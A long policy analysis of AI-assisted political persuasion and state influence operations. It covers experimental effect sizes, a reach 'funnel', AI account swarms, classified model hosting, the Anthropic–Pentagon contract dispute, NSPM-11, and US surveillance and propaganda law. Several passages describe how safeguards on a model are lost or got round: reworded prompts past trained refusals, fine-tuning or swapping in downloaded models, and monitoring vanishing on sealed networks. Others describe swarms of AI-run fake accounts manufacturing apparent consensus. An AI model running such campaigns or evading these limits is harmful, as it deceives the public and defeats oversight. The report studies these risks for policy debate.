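Most of the change in opinion fades. In a follow-up with participants from the debate study 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A better model wouldn't obviously prevent this, because people forget and hear other arguments. Repeating the message would help, but the campaign would have to reach the same people again.

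### A paid chat and a stranger's post

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to hold a conversation. In the Science study, people had to reply at least twice but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many found the chats interesting. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

The experiments measured what happens when a person agrees to give a persuader several minutes of attention and nobody argues the other side. Someone scrolling past a stranger's post about a naval base may read only a few words, and if they stop, they may find neighbours arguing the opposite below it. The experiments also took place in a few countries, mainly Britain and the United States. A foreign influence operation may work in a language that the model knows less well, among people with good reason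 to distrust unfamiliar accounts.

The money probably did not create the whole effect, because little of the change would have lasted for months if participants had just said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. The bigger problem is getting people to join the conversation at all.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to try to get people to talk to a chatbot. One advertisement offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

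The researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. The comparison favours chatbots by assuming that they work as well in real life as in a survey, while advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their survey effect. The 1 per cent was the lowest guess among 12 experts. Their median guess was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter.

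### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best field evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

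The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

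Four in ten people assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did get the message changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because it was usually a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else. Even so, users with the altered chatbot were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

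This tested what the owner of a popular chatbot could do. Persuasion was probably easier than usual because few people have firm views on the chosen topic. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company or government willing to retrain the model might achieve more. Fake accounts have a disadvantage compared with a chatbot because nobody has asked them for help.

### A funnel with a million people

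A simple calculation shows how the stages combine. Suppose a campaign puts its messages in front of 1 million people, 1 per cent of them enter a conversation, and each of those 10,000 shifts by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift across the million is:

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points

The 1 per cent figure is close to what Chen and colleagues achieved by offering a dollar, so it is a generous assumption for a stranger's account. Ten points is roughly the effect measured for the best-coached debaters and the slowed-down model. The table changes one assumption at a time.

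| Assumption changed | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.1 |
| **A model with ten times the training compute** (11.6 points per conversation) | 0.116 |
| **The most persuasive set-up in the Science study** (15.9 points) | 0.159 |
| **2 per cent of people converse** | 0.2 |
| **10 per cent converse** | 1 |
| **0.1 per cent converse** | 0.01 |
| **Opinions measured 5 to 10 months later** (about 14 per cent of the effect left) | 0.014 |

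Doubling either number in the formula doubles the result, but the two have very different ranges. The most persuasive set-up in the Science study would raise the 10 points by about 60 per cent, whereas the share of people who talk could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1 per cent. The campaign's success therefore depends mostly on delivery, which a better model does little to improve.

An effect that is small on average can still matter. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 per cent. If that share of the 10,000 people who talked changed their vote, the campaign would gain 500 votes. That could decide a council election in the port town, if the million people included enough of its voters.

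Delivery is much easier for a government that controls the apps its own citizens use. It could build a chatbot into a service that everyone needs, such as one for paying taxes, and have it raise politics openly. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, warns in the newsletter *Import AI 462* that leaving persuasive AI solely to governments would concentrate power, and that authoritarian regimes could use it to stay in office. But a chatbot that citizens use could not run on a sealed network.

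### Swarms of AI accounts

The funnel assumes that persuasion needs a conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January 2026 article in Science by 22 researchers (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues), challenges that assumption. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that run many fake accounts, coordinate with one another and adapt to the community they have joined. The main danger, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, is the illusion of widespread agreement. A resident who sees thirty apparent neighbours oppose the naval base may conclude that the whole town opposes it, even without replying to any of them.

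If seeing such a crowd moved each of the million people by only a tenth of a point, the swarm would have the same total effect as the conversations in the funnel. So the low rate of conversation doesn't refute the warning. But the article is an expert forecast and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The main objection is that a swarm also has to reach people. The Chinese police-linked programme had many fake accounts, but very few of the posts one unit counted drew much response. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments showed how persuasive models can be, also point out that platforms control who can open an account, and that exposure can matter more than message quality for mass persuasion. Accounts that always agree with one another may also be detectable, and the swarm researchers recommend looking for statistically unlikely agreement.

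Swarms are most plausible in small online communities. Thirty invented residents would have little influence on a national platform but could dominate a town forum with 200 regular members. Keeping their life stories consistent for months is much harder than writing posts, so this is one of the few propaganda tasks where a frontier model might be clearly better than a small one. But the swarm would have to react to other people within minutes, which is difficult from a sealed network.

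### What classified hosting could add

A state that runs the model itself in a classified facility might be able to tune it for persuasion, give it secret data about targets, and keep its use private from the model's developer.

The reward-model experiments documented that tuning makes models more persuasive. A commercial developer might refuse to tune a model for propaganda, but a state with its own copy of the weights could do it anyway. However, the gain was larger for open models than for commercial ones, so tuning is a stronger reason to download an open model than to install a frontier one. Tuning also requires records of how real people responded to thousands of messages, which a sealed network can't produce. Any claim that a state has tuned a classified model this way is speculative.

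Whether **secret data** would make a message much more persuasive is speculative. Personalisation added less than half a point in the Science study and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the Science study used facts such as age, party and existing opinions, while an intelligence agency may know from intercepted calls that a councillor is in debt or has fallen out with the mayor. The agency could also use the debt for blackmail, which might work but doesn't need a language model.

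The data would probably help more with choosing and reaching targets, though this is an inference from the funnel. Suppose an agency picks 1,000 people whose views matter, learns which groups they belong to and whom they trust, and gets 20 per cent of them to talk. With the same 10-point effect, the average shift across the 1,000 is 2 points, twenty times the figure for the million. Total persuasion is only a fiftieth as large, but it is concentrated on people who can influence the decision. A classified model suits this work because it can search the secret files.

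If the developer could not see how its model was used, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the method by which they exposed most of the campaigns described earlier. This is a safe inference from how sealed networks work. A campaign might therefore last for years instead of months and build a real following, which would help with delivery.

Classified hosting would keep the prompts private, but the posts would still appear on somebody else's platform, where the platform's staff and outside researchers could study them. Researchers found US Central Command's covert accounts in 2022 without seeing any prompts. A downloaded model would also hide the prompts equally well. The strongest case for classified hosting is therefore that the model could use secret data, mainly to choose targets.

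### Could AI make campaigns worse?

Some of this evidence fits Emerson Brooking's view that AI tends to make American influence campaigns stupider. The most persuasive chatbots made the most false claims, and a journalist could expose any of them. Users noticed bias even in a chatbot whose makers had told it to be subtle. And when posts cost almost nothing, an office can easily produce more of them instead of finding out why people don't read them.

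However, audiences in the experiments were bad at spotting errors. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not protect people either. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI.

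Brooking is probably wrong if he means that AI writes less persuasive messages, but he has a good point about the people in charge. A team that works in secret has few outsiders to tell it that a plan is foolish, and a model that agrees too readily won't provide that criticism. If the team's superiors judge it by the number of posts, as the Chinese unit's reports suggest can happen, a more capable model may only increase the amount of ineffective propaganda it produces.

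## Who decides what the model may refuse, the company or the state?

Once a model is installed on a government's sealed network, the government decides almost everything about how its staff use the model. The developer can still choose what to train the model to refuse before delivery, and it can decline to supply the next version. In 2026 Anthropic also insisted on a contract that barred two uses, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI accepted "any lawful use" instead. The known terms of their contracts don't mention propaganda.

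### Four places to put a limit

Suppose an officer asks a model to write posts for 50 fake accounts. The contract may forbid this, usually through the developer's usage policy (its rules for customers). The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers, may block the request. Or the developer's staff may notice the activity later and close the account.

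Trained refusals survive the move to a sealed network better than other safeguards, because they are part of the model's weights. They stay in place until someone fine-tunes or replaces the model, although a user may find a wording that gets around them. A filter remains only if the operator installs it, and whoever controls its settings decides what it blocks. The contract still applies, but monitoring mostly disappears, so the developer can't easily find out whether the customer is breaking it.

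Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon produced the most detailed public account of these limits on government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, has a filter that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test each replacement before staff may use it. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

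OpenAI says it kept more control in its Pentagon deal. It runs and updates its own filters in the classified cloud, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved. The company also says it won't supply models without safety training. If the arrangement works as described, all four limits can exist on a secret network. But a cleared engineer who saw something troubling could not lawfully describe it to a journalist, so the company might learn of misuse that the public never hears about. Anthropic may have had people in a similar position. Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA.

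### Claude Gov and the exceptions for governments

*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic's announcement of its government models, says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". One ordinary reason to want this is that a public chatbot may suspect a leak when it sees a Secret marking and decline to summarise the document for an analyst who is cleared to read it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution.

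The announcement does not list which refusals changed. Outsiders therefore don't know how Claude Gov would respond to the officer with the fake accounts.

Anthropic also relaxes its usage policy for some governments. *Expanding access to Claude for government* allows selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as "identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns". An agency may therefore use Claude to help expose another state's propaganda, but not to run its own disinformation campaign. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* keeps the bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

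Those two pages do not reliably show what the Pentagon was allowed to do. By January 2026, the policy covering the Pentagon's work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether that policy still banned disinformation campaigns. The published exceptions also cover only models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low grade on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic had released a model under the stricter Level 3 safeguards by May 2025.

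### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. They were on good terms. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July, an agreement worth up to $200 million. But the department now wanted the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but refused to drop two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that select and kill people without a human decision).

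Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. The US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, six days earlier had added to the mistrust between the department and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that a question from an Anthropic executive made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working.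 Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to its use of the technology in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus considering treating Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

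Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

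### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The older law, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a sensitive system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully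 understands.

The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that good intentions made no difference. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

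As that reply points out, a developer loses control of the copy installed on a sealed network but keeps control of the next version, and a frontier model needs replacing within months to stay at the frontier. However, the department can test each new version and keep the old one if it doesn't like the result. This makes it harder to see how Anthropic could cause the disaster that worried Katsas, in which "overly constrained AI models" shut down during an operation. A model could still refuse an order in a situation nobody had tested. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon would have the same problem with another company's model.

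Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she argued the law was not meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

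### What the other companies accepted

xAI agreed first. It had told the Pentagon by mid-February that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A defence official then confirmed a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems, as reported in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). SpaceX was meanwhile competing in a Pentagon contest to build autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have suited it.

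OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

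The weapons clause depends partly on the Pentagon's own rules, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law doesn't usually work that way and that the existing rules have wide loopholes anyway. The published wording gives some support to each side. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023), but its general reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy" is undated. This could soon matter because the White House ordered an update of that directive in June.

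Google followed in late April with a contract under which the system reportedly "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist, described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

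| Company | Permitted use | Filters | Surveillance and weapons | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (until the 2026 break) | Set by a usage policy for the Pentagon | Score prompts but can't block them | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Public policy bans disinformation campaigns; Pentagon version unclear |
| **OpenAI** | All lawful purposes | OpenAI runs and updates them | No intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where rules require it | No published term |
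| **Google** | All lawful use (reported) | Google adjusts them on request (reported) | "Should not be used" (reported) | No reported term |
| **SpaceX (xAI)** | All lawful use (reported) | Not known | No reported limits | No reported term |

### A different deal for the NSA

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House was negotiating to keep it elsewhere in government. Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in April, and the next steps were to involve departments other than the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In May, officials said that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the contract left out the term "any lawful use" and included an exception barring the model's use on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. Intelligence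 officials hoped it would lead to a similar agreement with OpenAI, whose Pentagon contract excludes the NSA.

The NSA was therefore ready to accept a limit much like one that Hegseth had called an attempt to seize "veto power". The officials said this was because the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. The limit would change little for the two agencies, but the Pentagon wanted more flexibility.

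It is unclear whether the two sides signed the contract or whether any other company received the same terms. The NSA was reportedly still using Mythos in August, which would fit either a signed contract or a temporary permission like the one Wiles had given. Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the White House limits. Anthropic soon began restoring access for selected organisations with the government's permission, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

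### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

In June the White House made the Pentagon's worry about unreliable suppliers a general policy. Section 2(c) of its NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system agencies depend on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies may enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means".

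The rule applies to what a company could do, whatever it intends. On a plain reading, Claude Gov would largely comply, since Anthropic can't access it after delivery. OpenAI's filters seem harder to reconcile with the rule, because the company updates them itself and they are designed to block certain uses. OpenAI could ask for approval before each change, but the government would then have the final decision on what the filters block. Refusals that a developer trained into the model before delivery are less clearly covered, because the agency can test for them before accepting the model.

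The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", so a contract that openly excludes one use might still be acceptable under it, provided the company can't enforce the exclusion by switching the system off. That would explain how the White House could support the NSA contract and issue NSPM-11 within weeks of each other.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can terminate for default, if the supplier has broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a firm like Palantir. The memorandum doesn't define how many refusals make a pattern.

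Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver could cover the NSA's use of Mythos, but whether one does is speculative.

### Should a company have a say?

Both sides agree that governments should make military decisions. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A company that decides which lawful operations may use its product is making policy without answering to voters, who can remove a president but not a chief executive.

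A supplier's veto would also be most dangerous in an emergency, when an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company lawyer's approval. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

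The opposing argument is that limiting a model to "lawful" uses could still allow mass surveillance. A government may be able to buy Americans' location records, shopping histories and other data legally. Sorting through these data used to take so many people that few citizens were examined closely, but a model could compile a file on everyone without any change in the law. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data suggests that its negotiators also saw this gap.

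Democracies usually notice such gaps when a newspaper exposes a practice, somebody sues or voters complain. If the practice is on a classified network, none of this may happen for decades. Congress could act before a scandal, but Axios reported in April that it was far from passing any limits on military AI. The company that supplies the model may then be the only party outside government able to object.

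The state has a strong case against a supplier that can interfere with a running system, but the court record shows that Anthropic couldn't. Its case against a restriction written into a contract is weaker, because the department can read the terms before signing and buy from another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to buy elsewhere, but she objected to punishing the company for its views.

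Company limits are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, and it couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed the rest. A restriction at one company also does little for the public if other companies will do the work. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, the Pentagon turned to competitors with looser terms.

### Does any term cover propaganda?

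Anthropic fought over two uses, surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. An influence operation aimed at voters in a foreign port town involves neither. OpenAI's published clauses and the reported wording of Google's contract would permit such an operation if it was lawful, and the NSA contract apparently would too if the operation used no data about Americans. In section 2(d) of NSPM-11, the White House forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but does not mention influence operations.

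Anthropic's public ban on disinformation campaigns is the only known term that comes close to barring propaganda. If the Pentagon's version of the policy still contained that ban in late 2025, Anthropic probably offered to drop it, since the company held out over only two other restrictions. This is an inference, and the deal fell through. The ban also might not cover propaganda that misleads people with true statements.

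That leaves the model's trained refusals. ChatGPT's training made it refuse to plan the Takaichi campaign. A model with the same training might also refuse an American officer on a secret network, but the officer could use a downloaded model instead.

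## Which laws apply, and who can check?

American law limits how the government collects information about Americans and bars most propaganda aimed at them, but almost none of it mentions AI. An agency may therefore break no rule by running a model on data it already holds or has bought. A military team may lawfully publish AI-written propaganda abroad even if Americans read it. Several bodies can check what happens on classified networks, but the government's privacy board has had only one of its five seats filled since early 2025. In June 2026 the White House withdrew the most detailed public rules on AI in national security work and has not published a replacement.

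### Surveillance rules built around collection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to read someone's messages. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's home abroad, so agencies need no warrant to spy on most foreigners overseas. The amendment gives weaker protection to information that people hand to companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to get seven days of location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers.

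Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. If the target corresponds with an American, the agency gets those messages too. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, notes that three federal appeals courts have found this incidental collection lawful without a warrant. Searching the stored messages for information about a particular American is more contested. In one of those three cases, a district judge later ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant for such searches.

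According to PCLOB, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. Congress nevertheless let the law expire in June 2026. Collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most other foreign intelligence collection, including interception abroad. No court approves this work. Agencies follow procedures, signed by the Attorney General, that restrict what staff may collect, keep and share about Americans. The procedures are looser for "publicly available" information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual defines to include anything the public can buy.

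These rules control collection more tightly than analysis, partly because analysis used to be expensive. If an agency lawfully held travel, shopping and location records on all of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States and wanted a 2,000-token profile of each, it would need to generate 520 billion tokens. At the rate assumed earlier, 48 racks of chips would do this in under two days, though reading the records would take longer. At an hour per profile, the same work would occupy about 130,000 human staff for a year. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this, but an agency could now afford to.

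Section 702's search rules are also hard to apply to language models, because they define a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve stored messages. The strictest rules apply when a term, such as a phone number, identifies an American. But an analyst could ask a model to find everyone who mentioned a ship at a certain port, and get back an American's call without naming any American. It is unclear whether that would count as a query about an American. The problem predates language models, since PCLOB reports privacy risks from a "filter function" that the FBI previously used in its main FISA system.

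A 2014 law generally stops agencies from keeping Americans' private communications collected without a court order for more than five years, although it has many exceptions. Even if an agency deletes a file on time, a model fine-tuned on that file may still reproduce parts of it.

Agencies also need a lawful purpose when they use data, as defenders of the current rules can fairly point out. If a model discards millions of irrelevant messages, staff may see fewer private communications. But these protections depend on each agency's own procedures, which the executive branch can rewrite. Britain has a stronger rule. Under its Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant, approved by a senior judge, to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, even one it bought. Parliament loosened this requirement in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no expectation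 of privacy.

The US House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* still calls for Congress to close this "data broker loophole" and require a court order for searches about Americans.

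### Propaganda and the home audience

No single American law bans government propaganda. Four laws matter most here, and each covers different agencies.

The covert-action statute (50 U.S.C. 3093) applies when the government secretly tries to influence conditions abroad. The President must approve each action in writing and ensure that the intelligence committees are notified, normally before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may notify only eight congressional leaders. The statute forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". This is the clearest ban on secret domestic propaganda, but it depends on intent and applies only to operations that legally count as covert action.

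10 U.S.C. 2241a bars the Defense Department from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law authorises it. Congress did not define propaganda. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has read similar bans narrowly. In 2009 it found that the Pentagon had not broken one of these bans by giving special briefings to retired officers who then appeared on television as independent analysts.

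The restrictions in the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 apply only to the State Department and the agency that runs broadcasters such as Voice of America, though people often cite the act as a general ban on domestic propaganda. In 2012, Congress amended it to let these two bodies make their programmes for foreign audiences available to Americans. The act doesn't restrict the CIA or the military.

The defence authorisation act of December 2019 confirmed that the military may conduct secret operations "in the information environment", including to influence people in places where there is no fighting. Congress classed these operations as traditional military activities, which the covert-action statute excludes, and its definition covers operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The military can therefore run a campaign with a hidden sponsor without the written approval from the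 President that the CIA would need. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees on these operations every quarter.

### When a foreign post comes home

Suppose a US military team wants a foreign port town to reject a Chinese naval base. A model on a secret network helps plan the campaign. Another model, on an unclassified system, writes an English post in the voice of an invented local fisherman. An American radio host shares the post, and 200,000 Americans read it.

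The team probably broke none of these laws, because it spent the money to influence people abroad. The table shows how this depends on the sponsor.

| Who runs the account | Main limit | Does sharing by Americans break it? | Special notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military, in secret** | No propaganda purposes within the United States | Not if the purpose was foreign | Defence committees, every quarter |
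| **CIA, as covert action** | No intent to influence Americans | Not without that intent | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand |
| **State Department or US broadcaster** | No spending to influence American opinion | No, the law tolerates such exposure | None |

Suppose an AI agent runs the fisherman's account and answers everyone who replies. An American asks how the base would affect fishing, and the agent argues its position. One such exchange is hard to call an attempt to influence American opinion. The operation becomes harder to defend if the officers in charge continue it after learning that half the audience is American.

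An agent could also come to write for an American audience without anyone deciding that it should. If it writes more of whatever people share, and Americans do most of the sharing, its posts will come to suit American tastes. The legal tests depend on what officials intended, and they may have intended only to get more shares. A careful team could exclude American accounts from the agent's measure of success and stop the campaign if too many Americans joined in, although the team can't always tell where a user lives.

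Surveillance rules may also apply. US Special Operations Command wanted software that could look into the profiles of people who criticised its messages. If one of those critics were an American, the military's rules on collecting information about Americans could apply before the software wrote anything.

### What NSPM-11 took away

The Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, together with a framework for using AI in military and intelligence work. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses, listed "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

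The framework banned using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also banned intelligence reports based only on AI output, unless they carried a clear warning. The CIA's first AI-generated report would have needed such a warning if no person had contributed to it. High-impact uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action. The bans did not cover influence operations aimed at foreigners, so the framework would have done little to restrict AI propaganda abroad.

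NSPM-11 rescinded both the memorandum and its framework. The main public limits NSPM-11 places on use are the bans in section 2(d) on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little where the law has a gap. For example, an agency that compiles profiles from lawfully bought data may not be breaking the law. The censorship ban isn't limited to Americans, but flooding a discussion with AI posts is not censorship in the usual legal sense. Special Operations Command's wish to "suppress dissenting arguments" might involve flooding of this kind.

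The White House told the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director to issue an AI governance policy, with reporting requirements, within 90 days. It also promised a classified annex by the same date, 3 September 2026. In early December there was no public sign of the policy or of an unclassified summary of the annex. The annex may well exist, since a classified document would not normally be published. The absence of the policy is more troubling, because it is meant to set the rules that agencies must follow.

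The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets new rules on a related subject, the cybersecurity of secret government systems, and addresses the role of the same committee. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the memorandum lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives across government and sets deadlines for work on incident reporting. A report under cybersecurity rules is more likely to describe a break-in than an analyst who used an approved model for an improper search.

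NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term elsewhere. The definition covers breakdowns, attacks and data leaks, but not violations of people's rights. The classified annex may use the term.

### Readings of the memorandum

EPIC calls the civil liberties language "lip service", because the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to comply. It also objects that some passages refer to "American citizens", although constitutional rights and privacy laws also protect many noncitizens in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) ranks section 2(d) among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy on AI, but notes that the section has no oversight mechanism or reporting requirement of its own.

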